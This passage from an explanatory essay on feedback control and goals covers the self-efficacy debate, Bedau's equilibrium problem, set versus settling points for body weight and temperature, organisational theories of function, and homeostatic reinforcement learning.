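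Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly assigning who is ahead. In *On the mechanics of goal striving*, Thürmer, Scheier and Carver had people judge whether strings of letters were words, and promised a bonus for enough correct answers and enough fast ones. Halfway through, randomly assigned feedback put each person ahead on one of these goals and behind on the other. People then did worse on the goal they were ahead on and better on the other. This is good evidence that being ahead shifts effort, but easing off on one goal and shifting effort to the other may be a single effect. People who hurry make more mistakes, so trying to catch up on speed will reduce accuracy somewhat. Anyone who wanted the bonus also had a good reason to change tactics, whatever they felt. However, a further experiment in the same series found that feelings played a causal part.

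Which feelings matter, and when, is less settled. *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg, 2007) reports a diary study and two experiments in which the same feeling could raise or lower effort, depending on how close the person was to the goal. Good feelings led people to ease off when the goal was near. On the website of SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Seo and Patall describe research in which pride made students ease off the next day, but enjoyment and enthusiasm did not. This result fits the model, because pride is a response to progress already made, but it counts against the broader claim that any good feeling about a goal is a signal to do less.

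### People who choose harder goals

In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), the psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke objected that error reduction is only half of motivation. They argued that people also create discrepancies by taking on challenges, and then work to reduce them.

A runner who has been trying to finish 10 kilometres in 50 minutes does it. Her error is now zero, and a control loop with that reference would keep her at 50 minutes. Instead, she decides to aim for 45, which creates an error of 5 minutes. If she only wanted a small error, she could have kept the old target or chosen 60 minutes. A thermostat that could change its own setting, and that only minimised its error, would choose the room's current temperature.

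The usual reply appeals to the hierarchy of control loops. Jeffrey Vancouver, an organisational psychologist who defends control theory, points out in *Response to Bandura* that nearly every theory of self-regulation includes a hierarchy, Bandura's among them. If the runner wants to be someone who keeps improving, a higher loop for improvement can lower her target time. This creates an error in her running, and the higher loop reduces its own error by getting her to run faster. The same can happen in machines. Suppose a landlord's computer controls the monthly fuel bill and turns a thermostat down from 20 degrees to 17 when the bill gets too high. The room is now 3 degrees too warm, so the computer has created an error in the thermostat even though both devices only reduce error.

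A system made only of error-reducing loops can therefore create a discrepancy. But this doesn't yet explain the runner's behaviour, because a higher goal can be added afterwards to fit whatever she does. If she aims for 45 minutes, she wants to improve; if she stays at 50, she wants to be a steady runner; if she gives up running, she wants a balanced life. Carver and Scheier's model makes this problem worse, because a runner who reaches her target sooner than expected should ease off, but with one more loop she should raise her target.

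To make the reply testable, a researcher has to apply the test for the controlled variable one level up, by naming the higher variable beforehand and disturbing it. If the runner is controlling her rank in her club, for example, she should choose a harder target when several faster runners join and relax it when they leave. If she is controlling her own improvement, other people's times should make no difference. The rate loop also predicts that once she reaches her goal and her progress stops, she should start to feel dissatisfied if she still expects to progress. People used to fast progress should therefore look for a new goal sooner than people used to slow progress.

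Even a successful test would not fully answer the objection. Always improving, like jumping as high as possible, is a goal with no value that the runner could reach and hold. She may also have chosen 45 minutes because she thought it worth the trouble. A higher loop can account for the new target, but that doesn't show that her judgement was only the operation of that loop.

Locke's best-known finding is that people given specific, difficult goals generally do better than people asked to do their best. Control theorists expect the same result, since a higher reference produces more output, so the finding does not help to decide the matter.

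### Can confidence make people do worse?

Bandura used the term "self-efficacy" for a person's belief that they can do a particular thing. Hundreds of studies had found that people with more self-efficacy perform better, and Bandura held that it makes them aim higher and persist longer. Control theorists noticed that confidence could also have the opposite effect. To decide how much to study, a student compares the score she wants with the score she thinks she could get now. If she overestimates the score she could get now, she sees a smaller gap, or error, and studies less, just as a thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor heats a room too little.

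Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001), in *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, tested how confidence relates to performance by following 56 students through repeated games of Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden pattern of colours from the feedback on each guess. A player's confidence rose after a good game, but higher confidence then predicted worse performance in the next one. Vancouver reports that average confidence and average performance correlated at .54 across players, so better players still tended to be more confident.

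This pattern can arise partly from arithmetic. If a player averages 5 points over three games and scores 8 in the first, the other two must average 3.5. If the analysis compares each game with the player's own average, any measure that rises after a good game will then seem to predict a bad one. Two studies that Vancouver and three colleagues published in 2002 avoid this problem. In one, the experimenters raised some players' confidence, and those players did worse in the next game. In the other, more confident players made more logical errors (guesses that earlier feedback should have ruled out), apparently because they stopped thinking too soon.

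Bandura and Locke replied in 2003 that the evidence as a whole, including nine meta-analyses, showed that confidence improves motivation and performance. They also dismissed Mastermind as guesswork. Vancouver answered that some people were consistently better at it than others, which could not happen in a game of pure chance, and that he and his colleagues had excluded any game that a player solved on the first guess. In 2012 Bandura published a table of 20 alleged faults in four of Vancouver's papers. Vancouver, who was defending his own work, classed 15 of them as false or mostly false and the other five as true but trivial.

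His answer about the game is convincing, but his point about the large body of opposing evidence is more important. If a study only observes that confident people do well, their confidence may have produced their success, their success may have produced their confidence, or both. A meta-analysis of such studies has the same weakness, however many it includes. Experiments that raise confidence and then find better performance, which Bandura and Locke also cited, don't have this weakness.

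Later work by Vancouver and colleagues suggests how both sides could be right. In a 2006 study, students estimated, usually two days before an exam, what grade they would get if they took it immediately. When students felt better prepared than usual, they planned to study less and tended to do worse. In 2008 Vancouver and two other colleagues proposed that people with too little confidence don't try at all, but once they have enough to try, more confidence reduces their effort because the task seems to need less.

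Suppose a student wants 80 points on the exam and would actually get 60 if she took it today. Each hour of study adds 2 points, and she is willing to study for at most 15 hours.

| Score she thinks she would get today | Hours that seem necessary | Hours she studies | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 50 | 15 | 15 | 90 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 70 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

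Comparing the first two rows suggests that confidence helps, while comparing the rest suggests that it hurts. The example assumes that the student sticks to her plan. If she took a practice test every evening, she would soon find out that she was at 60, not 70, and the effect of her overconfidence would mostly disappear.

An anagram experiment fits this. Participants knew that an anagram might have no solution, one or several, which made it hard to tell how well they were doing. *Television Is Still "Easy" and Print Is Still "Tough"?*, a review of research on mental effort, reports that confidence was associated with worse later performance when this uncertainty was high and better performance when it was low.

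A 2013 meta-analysis by Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo pooled studies that followed the same people over time. Confidence correlated with later performance at about .23, but at only .06 after they controlled for steady trends, such as everyone improving with practice. Past performance still predicted confidence at about .30. These results make it unlikely that confidence usually has a large effect in either direction from one attempt to the next. They don't rule out larger effects that cancel out across situations, which we would expect from the exam example.

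These ideas have since been used in broader models of behaviour. *A computational cognitive model of behaviors and decisions that modulate pandemic transmission* draws on earlier simulations in which people gain confidence from their own successes, on Vancouver's point about confidence and effort, and on Bandura's claim that people seldom attempt what seems too hard. So the question has largely shifted from whether confidence helps or hurts to when it does each. This shift is compatible with feedback loops, but not with the claim that people generally do worse as they grow more confident.

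### Differences between people

Colin DeYoung's *Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (2015) uses feedback to explain personality. He describes a cycle in which a goal becomes active, and the person chooses an action, carries it out, interprets what happened, and compares it with the goal. Everyone has the mechanisms that run this cycle, but their settings vary from person to person. DeYoung argues that the five broad traits psychologists find in descriptions of personality reflect these differences.

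| Trait | What it reflects, according to DeYoung |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | How strongly a person responds to and pursues rewards |
| Neuroticism | How readily a person becomes defensive in the face of threat or uncertainty |
| Openness | How much a person explores ideas and perceptions |
| Conscientiousness | How well a person protects long-term goals from distraction |
| Agreeableness | How far a person fits his or her goals to other people's |

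DeYoung distinguishes traits from what he calls characteristic adaptations, the particular goals, interpretations and strategies that people acquire during their lives. For example, one woman may follow a training plan while another, equally conscientious, follows the daily hours of a convent. Their conscientiousness helps explain why they keep to their schedules, but understanding why each has her particular schedule requires knowing about her life.

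Some evidence connects the traits with Carver and Scheier's account of feeling. In *Velocity Explains the Links between Personality States and Affect*, Wilt and colleagues (2017) ran two two-week studies in which they repeatedly asked people how they were behaving, how they felt and how fast they were moving towards their goals. They tested whether people feel good when they act in an outgoing way because they think they are making progress, and bad when they are anxious or moody because they think they are falling behind. The data supported the links between behaviour, perceived progress and feeling. But feeling could also affect perceived progress, since people in a good mood may overestimate their progress.

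DeYoung's theory is harder to test than the claims about progress and effort. Psychologists identified the five traits from which descriptions of people go together, and DeYoung then matched each trait to a function in the cycle. The matches are often plausible, but the cycle alone gives no particular reason to expect five traits, or these five. The theory would gain more support if measurements of the mechanisms, such as how much a person's effort rises with the size of a reward, predicted that person's traits better than rival theories do.

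## When is a stable state a goal and not just a resting point?

A marble in a bowl clearly has no goal, unlike the runners and students studied in self-regulation psychology. But it also returns to one state, the bottom of the bowl, from any starting point and after a push in any direction. In 1992 the philosopher Mark Bedau used such cases in *Goal-directed systems and the good* to argue that cybernetics had not explained what a goal is.

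Bedau criticised the view that a system has a goal if it tends to reach or maintain some state despite interference. Ernest Nagel, a leading defender of this view, looked for plasticity and persistence. A system's behaviour is plastic if it can reach the state by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts when something threatens to prevent the state. A woodpecker hunting for grubs shows both, since it tries another tree if the first has none and flies back if the wind blows it off the trunk. But the marble shows both too. Bedau uses the term "equilibrium problem" for the task of finding a condition that excludes marbles and pendulums but not woodpeckers.

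One response is to accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel rejected this because almost every process that restores an equilibrium would then count as goal-directed, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that this view assigns the wrong goal to a faulty system. If a broken thermostat held a room at 12 degrees whatever the dial read, its goal would be 12 degrees. But not all philosophers share the intuition that the marble lacks a goal. Tugby, in *Teleology*, allows that the water and rock cycles might well be goal-directed, along with houseplants and thermostats.

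Another response is that a stable state becomes a goal when people take an interest in it. Bedau objects that undiscovered species have goals too, and that caring whether a marble reaches the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

### Conditions that a pendulum can meet

Defenders of Nagel's view suspected that marbles and pendulums were too simple to have goals. Nagel's example of a goal-directed system is the one that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water, in which the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. He proposed that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment does not determine the values of the others. Bedau examined several ways of making this requirement precise, along with a later proposal by Robert Van Gulick.

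| Proposed condition | Why it fails, according to Bedau |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because its motion depends on gravity and on the local temperature, which changes the band's length |
| At least two independent forces restore the state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets it |
| Those restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles do not meet it, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
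| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most systems with real goals do not meet it, because their restoring forces match the disturbing ones |
| The two are independent except for the balance that the system itself creates | The marble meets it, because the balance disappears if someone shatters the bowl |
| The causal path from disturbance to restoration is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum meets it |

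In reply to a critic, Nagel added the exception for balance that the system itself creates, and he explained it with Watt's governor. If someone unhooks the governor from the engine, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the balls, so the match between speed and spread depends on how the machine is built as well as on the laws of nature. Bedau's answer is good, because the marble's return also depends on how the bowl is built.

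Bedau's case against Van Gulick's proposal is weaker. He imagines a steel bob hanging on a rubber band beneath a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The apparatus is in a chamber without gravity, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the temperature of the rubber. Most of this complexity lies outside the path from a push to the bob's return. The vehicles change the band's length whatever the bob is doing, and the magnet still pulls a displaced bob straight back. To make the path itself indirect, an engineer could add a camera that measures the bob's angle and a circuit that adjusts the magnet to match. This machine would be a feedback controller, and it would no longer be obvious that it lacks a goal.

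### Sensing, comparing and spending energy

A control theorist can answer that the machine with the camera, unlike the other pendulums, senses a variable, compares it with a reference value, and uses the difference to control a supply of energy that the disturbance does not provide. When someone pushes a marble up the side of a bowl, the push supplies the only energy available to bring the marble back. Cold air entering a room, by contrast, does not supply the heater's fuel. This criterion excludes all of Bedau's pendulums but includes the thermostat. Bedau mentions theories based on internal feedback only in a note, where he asserts that they are "subject to analogous conclusions" without working through a case.

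The answer assumes that we can tell what counts as feedback. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, pointed out that nobody had examined this assumption carefully. Critics such as Taylor and Scheffler had attacked the 1943 paper's behaviouristic method and its use of the word "teleological", but they and their opponents largely took the concept of feedback for granted.

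The marble shows why intuition is not enough here. Suppose the bowl gets steeper in proportion to the distance from its centre. Let x be the marble's position, r the position of the centre and k the steepness. The force on the marble is then

F = k(r − x)

This has the same form as the equation for the thermostat's heat output, with the marble's position in place of the perceptual signal. If a steady breeze pushes the marble with force D, it comes to rest where k(r − x) + D = 0, which gives x = r + D/k. With a breeze of 2 units, the marble rests 0.2 centimetres from the centre if the steepness is 10 units per centimetre, and 0.02 centimetres away if it is 100. A steeper bowl therefore has the same effect as a higher loop gain, and someone with only the equations could call the centre of the bowl a reference value.

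The difference between a goal and a resting point must lie in whether separate parts sense the system's state and act on it. If a thermostat's sensor is disconnected, the heater still works. A cistern's float valve also has separable parts, because water still flows from the mains if someone unhooks the float. When a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl, the slope does both jobs, so neither can be removed without the other.

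Controlling a supply of energy is not enough to make a stable state a goal. If the sun's core becomes slightly hotter, it expands, which cools it and slows the fusion that heats it. A small change in temperature thus controls a large release of the sun's own energy, although no separate part of the sun measures the temperature. A control theorist can exclude the sun but keep Watt's governor by requiring a separate sensor. Requiring a separate reference signal as well would exclude the governor and perhaps much of human physiology.

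### Does the body defend its weight?

A settling point is a level at which a system comes to rest because opposing influences balance, with no reference signal specifying it. *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a lake. Rain flows in, and water flows out faster the deeper the lake is at its outlet. When rainfall increases, the level rises until the outflow matches the new inflow, and then stays there.

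Human body weight may stay nearly stable because the body controls it, or only because a heavier body uses more energy. Speakman and colleagues calculate that an average 45-year-old man in western Europe uses about 5,180 megajoules of energy a year and gains half a kilogram, so he takes in only 0.27 per cent more energy than he uses. This close match doesn't show which explanation is right, because a lake balances its inflow and outflow just as well without having a goal.

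Speakman and colleagues describe a man who weighs 70 kilograms and eats and uses 12 megajoules a day. When he cuts his intake to 9 megajoules a day, he loses weight and uses less energy as he gets lighter. He stops losing weight when his energy use has also fallen to 9 megajoules, which happens at 52.5 kilograms if his energy use is strictly proportional to his weight. When he goes back to eating 12 megajoules, he slowly returns to 70 kilograms. An observer who saw only his weight might conclude that he had been defending it, though nothing in him specified 70 kilograms.

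The observer could learn more by watching what the man eats. In this passive model he eats exactly 12 megajoules a day after the diet, but if his body is working to restore his weight, he should eat more until he has regained it. In the Minnesota Experiment, which Ancel Keys and colleagues reported in 1950, volunteers on a very low-calorie diet lost about a quarter of their weight. When the restrictions ended they regained it quickly, apparently by overeating, and a later analysis linked the overeating partly to how much fat and lean tissue each had lost. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes experiments with the opposite result, in which overfed animals ate less than usual until their weight was back to normal. Two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days.

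These findings count strongly against the passive model, but they do not show that there is a set point. In 1977 the psychologists David Wirtshafter and John Davis proposed a settling-point model in which weight does affect eating. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, gives equations for it. If W is body weight, s is how strongly food stimulates eating, h is how strongly weight inhibits it, and g is a constant that converts the result into weight gained, then

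rate of change of W = g(s − hW)

Weight stops changing at W = s/h. A starved animal weighs less than this, so it overeats until its weight returns to s/h, even though the model contains no reference signal. Geary lists the paper by Speakman and colleagues among those that show a misunderstanding of settling points.

The set-point version adds a reference signal r and multiplies the error by a constant u:

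rate of change of W = g[s + u(r − hW)]

Weight now stops changing at W = r/h + s/(uh). But the right-hand side of the equation for the change in weight can be rearranged as g[(s + ur) − uhW], which is the settling-point equation with s + ur in place of s and uh in place of h. Any record of weight that fits one model therefore fits the other. The same difficulty arose with the driver whose reference might have been 50 metres or 1.8 seconds. Wirtshafter and Davis concluded that researchers should not assume a set point for weight until they find the reference signal in the brain. Geary wrote 41 years later that nobody had found it.

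Studies of brain-damaged rats show how hard it is to tell the models apart. Rats with damage to one part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, maintain a lower weight than before and return to it after a disturbance. The damage could have lowered r, but a larger h would have the same effect. Damage to another part makes rats fat, yet if their food is unappetising enough, they weigh no more than healthy rats. A raised set point does not readily explain this, but Wirtshafter and Davis could explain it by a weaker s. Geary, however, thinks a changed set point is a simpler explanation of why obese people find it so hard to keep weight off.

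The two models do raise the useful question of how strongly weight resists a lasting change. Suppose h is 1, weight is in kilograms, and tastier food raises s by 10. In the set-point model, the resting weight then rises by 10/u, so the animal gains 10 kilograms if u is 1 and half a kilogram if u is 20. *Models of body weight and fatness regulation* (Speakman and Hall, 2023) describes a view on which the set-point model and the passive model are the two ends of a range of feedback gain. On that view, the rise in obesity since the 1980s would suggest that the feedback gain is low, at least against increases in weight.

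Defenders of set points can reply that the set point has risen. Speakman and colleagues object that a point that changes with people's marriages and television habits is not "set". This is mainly an objection to the word, because a reference signal need not be constant. The more serious problem is that defenders can explain any weight by supposing a suitable change in a signal that nobody has measured.

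The best-known physical evidence concerns leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases and the brain detects. People who cannot make working leptin eat enormous amounts and become obese. This is good evidence that the brain receives a signal of how much fat the body has, which corresponds to a perceptual signal, but it is not evidence of a reference signal with which the brain compares it. Most obese people have plenty of leptin, and injecting more reduces their weight much less than a simple set-point model predicts.

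Alternatively, the body may actively resist only large changes. In the dual intervention point model, regulation is weak or absent between an upper and a lower limit and strong outside them, as in Blom's room, where the heater and the air conditioner had different settings. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (Müller, Geisler and colleagues, 2018) found no consensus on a model and no consistent evidence of biological control in studies of large populations. In 2023, Speakman and Hall concluded that experiments to decide between the models were still badly needed. Medical writers still use the term "set point". *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity* (2025) defends a set point for fat but describes it as a narrow range rather than a single value.

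The answer matters for psychology too, because theories that treat hunger as an error signal, or compute reward from bodily deficits, need a value from which to measure the error. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge assesses both set points and settling points in *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004). *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback*, a LessWrong post that refers readers to his paper for a similar discussion, argues that the brain's control of eating is certainly feedback control, but has a set point, a comparator and an error signal only in a loose sense.

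### Temperature control without a thermostat

Body temperature seems a better candidate for a set point, since it normally stays within a few tenths of a degree. Romanovsky (2006), in *Thermoregulation*, argues that even here no single controller compares the body's temperature with a reference signal. Shivering, sweating, changes in the skin's blood vessels and moving into the shade each have their own nerve pathways and respond to a different combination of skin and deep-body temperatures. They work together because they all act on the same body. Shivering, for example, warms the body and stops once the body is warm enough.

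Romanovsky's main evidence is that the thresholds can move separately. When a large dose of bacterial toxin sends an animal into shock, the brain temperature below which it starts producing extra heat drops by about 2 degrees, but the temperature above which it widens the blood vessels in its tail to lose heat drops by at most a few tenths of a degree. A shift in a single reference signal should have moved both. Some physiologists reply that the animal needs to keep those vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure. Romanovsky agrees, but answers that the thresholds are still separate, whatever the reason. He proposes calling the resulting temperature a "balance point".

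In *Revisiting Concepts of Thermal Physiology*, Mitchell, Maloney and colleagues (2025) agree that each response has its own threshold and that the body usually settles at some other temperature. Suppose a runner starts to sweat at 37 degrees and each further tenth of a degree adds 50 watts of cooling. Her temperature stops rising at 37.6 degrees if running produces 300 watts of extra heat, and at 38.2 degrees if it produces 600. The gap above 37 degrees is the leftover error of a proportional thermostat, and Mitchell and colleagues know of no evidence that any animal removes it by integral action.

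They think the nervous system combines temperatures from many parts of the body, including the skin, and regulates the combined value, whereas Romanovsky denied that any such computation was necessary. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018) presents a "dynamic federation" of independent loops as the consensus, but also allows that the regulated variable can be viewed as a temperature spread over the whole body. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about whether anything in the nervous system adds the temperatures up, and on either account the runner has no signal for 37.6 degrees.

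Even so, the runner differs from the lake because her nerves sense temperature, each response has a threshold that works as a local reference value, and her body uses water and energy to oppose the change in temperature. If that is enough for a goal, a system can have a goal that no one signal specifies. Whether a variable has a set point is then a separate question from whether keeping it stable is a goal.

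### The marble as an organ and as an instrument

Bedau doubted that any addition to a system's mechanism could solve the equilibrium problem. He proposed instead that marbles and pendulums lack goals because their behaviour is of no value to anything. He tested this by adding a benefit while leaving the marble's movements unchanged. In one example, an animal keeps its balance with an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. When the object stays at the bottom, the animal is steady, which is good for it. In the other, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how stable it is. In both cases the marble now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system.

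Bedau argues that the difference comes from the benefit rather than from the complexity of the animal or person. His counterexample is an equilibrium system that is part of a complicated solar system, with many moons and rings, where nothing has a goal.

Bedau proposes value as a necessary but not sufficient condition for having a goal. In a note he weakens the condition further by allowing that a system may have a goal if an appropriate person merely believed or intended that its behaviour would be of value. This covers a thermostat that goes on heating a polar station after everyone has left. The condition fits some human goals less well. A smoker may go out at midnight to find cigarettes while correctly believing that they only harm him, yet finding them is still his goal. Bedau could reply that they at least relieve his craving, but if relief from wanting something is enough of a benefit,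 nearly every goal a person has will meet the condition automatically.

A control theorist could also imagine a thermostat forming by accident on a lifeless planet. It would sense, compare and spend energy exactly as the polar station's does, but Bedau would have to say that only the station's thermostat has a goal. He could accept this, since he already holds that identical marbles can differ in the same way. But the thermostat example makes his view less attractive than the marble example does, because a thermostat does not seem too simple to have a goal.

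Bedau's proposal reverses the order of explanation that cyberneticians hoped for. If Bedau is right, we can establish that a system has a goal only after finding something that its behaviour benefits, or someone who thought it would benefit something. Defenders of the regulation view can avoid this problem by speaking of controlled variables and reference values rather than goals. But they must still explain why holding a variable steady amounts to valuing it in a person and not in a cistern.

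Bedau's proposal might seem circular, because he holds that a thing's end depends on what is good, while many philosophers since Aristotle have held that what is good for a thing depends on its natural function or end. He replies that his account is circular only if combined with that theory of the good, and perhaps not even then, depending on the details. If the two theories do form a circle, they can still be informative, because we can understand each idea without first knowing how it relates to the other.

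This is a reasonable defence of the concepts, but it does not help much with disputed cases. We can find out whether water makes a plant healthier without first deciding what the plant's goals are. Bedau contrasts the plant with the whirlpool in a draining bath, which also needs a supply of water to continue. He denies that the water is good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool has no interests and cannot be better or worse off. That seems right, but he admits that explaining it would take a theory of value, which he does not give. Someone who wants to know whether an amoeba or a self-repairing machine has goals needs that theory.

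### Systems that keep themselves going

Organisational theories try to derive a thing's norms from the way it keeps itself in existence. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno set out one version in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). A heart pumps blood, which keeps the rest of the body alive, and the rest of the body keeps the heart alive. On their account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that produces and maintains the part, and if the different parts of the system contribute in different ways. The heart ought to pump because the organisation it depends on would otherwise end.

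This account distinguishes some of Bedau's cases without a prior judgement about what is good. The marble has no function in the bowl, because the bowl does not depend on the marble's rolling. The animal's balance organ does have a function, because it keeps the animal upright and the animal grows and feeds it. A candle flame is harder to classify, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Mossio and colleagues exclude it because it has no parts that help maintain it in distinct ways. The account also excludes most thermostats, because they would last just as long if the room went cold.

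Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) that producing and maintaining itself is not enough to give an organism goals. This explains how being alive differs from being dead, but not why a hungry bacterium is worse off than a well-fed one, since both are alive. Di Paolo therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity, which is that the organism must be able to distinguish changes that bring it closer to the limits of survival from those that take it further away, and act on the difference before it reaches those limits. A bacterium that swims towards sugar while it still has some reserves does this. Adaptivity brings regulation back into the account and ties it to a need of the kind Jonas described.

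The main objection to these theories is that they show only what a system must do to continue, not that continuing is good. A feud between two families can also sustain itself, because each killing gives the other family a reason for the next, and the killers, informers and peacemakers play different roles in it. A truce would end the feud, but few people would say the truce was bad for the feud. A defender can reply that an organism produces its own cells, whereas a feud does not produce the people in it. That difference is real, but it is not obvious why it should turn a condition for survival into a norm.

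Reproduction raises another difficulty. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so their reproductive organs do little to help the individual fish survive. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno later argued that the relevant organisation can extend over several generations. This gives the organs a function, but the norm then belongs to the lineage, and spawning may still not be good for the individual fish.

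The theories also have trouble explaining failure. A stopped heart no longer helps to maintain the body, so it seems to have lost its function, yet we want to say that it still has that function and is failing to perform it. The usual reply is that the body needs a contribution from a part of that kind. But the theory then has to explain what makes a stopped heart a part of that kind without relying on what hearts did in the past, as rival theories of function do.

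Even a successful theory of this sort would explain what is good for a system, which is different from what the system values. Bedau notes that water is good for a plant, although the plant presumably takes no interest in it. Vitamin C was good for sailors long before anyone knew it existed. People also value things that are not good for them, as when a woman gives up her own safety to rescue a stranger. For most of her life, her kidneys may have helped keep her blood at about 90 per cent water. She would soon die without that regulated level, but she may never have had any attitude towards it.

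## Can good and bad be computed from the distance to a set point?

When a woman's blood is short of water, she usually feels thirsty, and water tastes better to her than it would after a litre of lemonade. So regulation may shape her attitudes. Perhaps an outcome is good for an agent to the extent that it moves a regulated variable towards its set point, and bad to the extent that it moves the variable away. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned this idea into a mathematical theory in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*.

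Keramati and Gutkin combined models of bodily regulation with reinforcement learning. Models of bodily regulation explain why a hungry animal should eat, but not how it learns where to find food. Reinforcement learning explains how an agent learns which actions bring the most reward, but not what makes something rewarding. If reward is defined as whatever animals seek, saying that animals seek reward is circular. They therefore defined reward in terms of the body's state.

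### Reward as a fall in drive

In their theory, "drive" measures how far an animal's internal state is from its set point. The reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

In a simplified case with one variable, the drive D is the square of the distance between the animal's present energy level h and the set point h\*, so D = (h\* − h)². The table shows how a meal worth 2 units affects animals in different states.

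| Before the meal | Drive before | After the meal | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units short | 25 | 3 units short | 9 | 16 |
| 3 units short | 9 | 1 unit short | 1 | 8 |
| 1 unit short | 1 | 1 unit over | 1 | 0 |
| At the set point | 0 | 2 units over | 4 | −4 |

The same meal has a high value for the first animal, no value for the third and a negative value for the fourth. This fits the finding that rats work harder for food when they are hungrier.

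The model also predicts caution. An animal 5 units short gets a reward of 16 from a certain meal of 2 units. If it gambles on an even chance of 4 units or nothing, its reward is either 24 or 0, which averages 12. It should therefore prefer the certain meal, although both options provide 2 units on average.

With several variables, the full formula raises each distance to a power, adds the results and takes a root. One version that agrees with the table is D = √(a⁴ + b⁴), where a is the shortage of food and b the shortage of water. If the first animal is also 5 units short of water, its drive falls from about 35.4 to 26.6 when it eats, so the meal's reward is only 8.8. Animals behave as if one unmet need reduces the value of meeting another. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

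Because the agent learns, it can also act before there is any error to correct. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns to do the same, because warming up at the cue keeps its temperature closer to the set point over the following hours.

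### Does seeking reward keep the body stable?

Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal discounts the future, meaning that it gives later rewards less weight, then seeking as much reward as possible also keeps it as close as possible to its set point. Suppose an animal is 5 units short of its set point and has three options, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9.

| Option | Rewards in order | Total without discounting | Total with discounting |
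|---|---|---|---|
| Eat 5 units now | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Wait one step, then eat 5 units | 0, then 25 | 25 | 22.5 |
| Starve until 10 units short, then eat 10 units | −75, then 100 | 25 | 15 |

Without discounting, a detour through starvation doesn't lower the total reward, because the large reward at the end makes up for the loss. With discounting, the total always equals the starting drive minus a fixed fraction of the drive the animal goes through on the way. The starting drive is the same for every option, so the option with the least deviation gives the most reward.

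The proof is correct, but Keramati and Gutkin draw the stronger conclusion that animals need to discount rewards to stay stable. That follows only if reward is a fall in drive. If the reward at each step were instead the negative of the remaining drive, the three options would score 0, −25 and −100 without discounting, and eating at once would still be best.

### Water through a tube

Some findings fit the model only with further assumptions. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouths of one group and through a tube into the stomachs of the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked more slowly as their thirst passed. The second group never switched, although each peck of the yellow key supplied the same amount of water.

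If reward were the actual fall in drive, both groups should have learned. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the animal uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much an outcome will reduce its drive, and learns from that estimate. This also explains why animals seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy.

To explain why animals keep eating very tasty food after they have had enough, Keramati and Gutkin also add a bonus, T, to the reward. If T is 8, an animal at its set point gets a reward of −4 + 8 = 4 from a meal of 2 units, so it eats. It would do the same without the bonus if its set point were 2 units higher, or if it overestimated its hunger by 2 units. Varying the meal size could distinguish the bonus from a raised set point, because for a meal of 4 units the same bonus is equivalent to raising the set point by only 1 unit. The need for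 a bonus means that the original definition does not cover everything that animals find rewarding.

Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge that their theory applies only to rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system, which leaves out companionship and novelty. Parents who sacrifice themselves for their young don't fit the theory either.

Later models have developed the theory mainly for bodily needs. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) models how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's present state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. The dopamine response to salt depends on the taste and on whether the animal needs sodium. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep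 homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) extends the approach to eating over long periods.

### Becoming a lawyer

In *Where does value come from?* (2019), the Oxford psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield argue that people's goals work like bodily set points. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game's program awards points, but nothing in nature does, and the taste of an apple reaches an animal through the same senses as everything else. The animal therefore has to work out for itself what the apple is worth.

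They propose that a person has a present state and a desired state on many dimensions, including hunger, wealth, health and moral worth. An outcome has value if it brings the person closer to the desired state. For example, once a student adopts the goal of becoming a lawyer, an evening of revision has value because it brings her closer to law school. She does not need to compare the total reward of every possible career.

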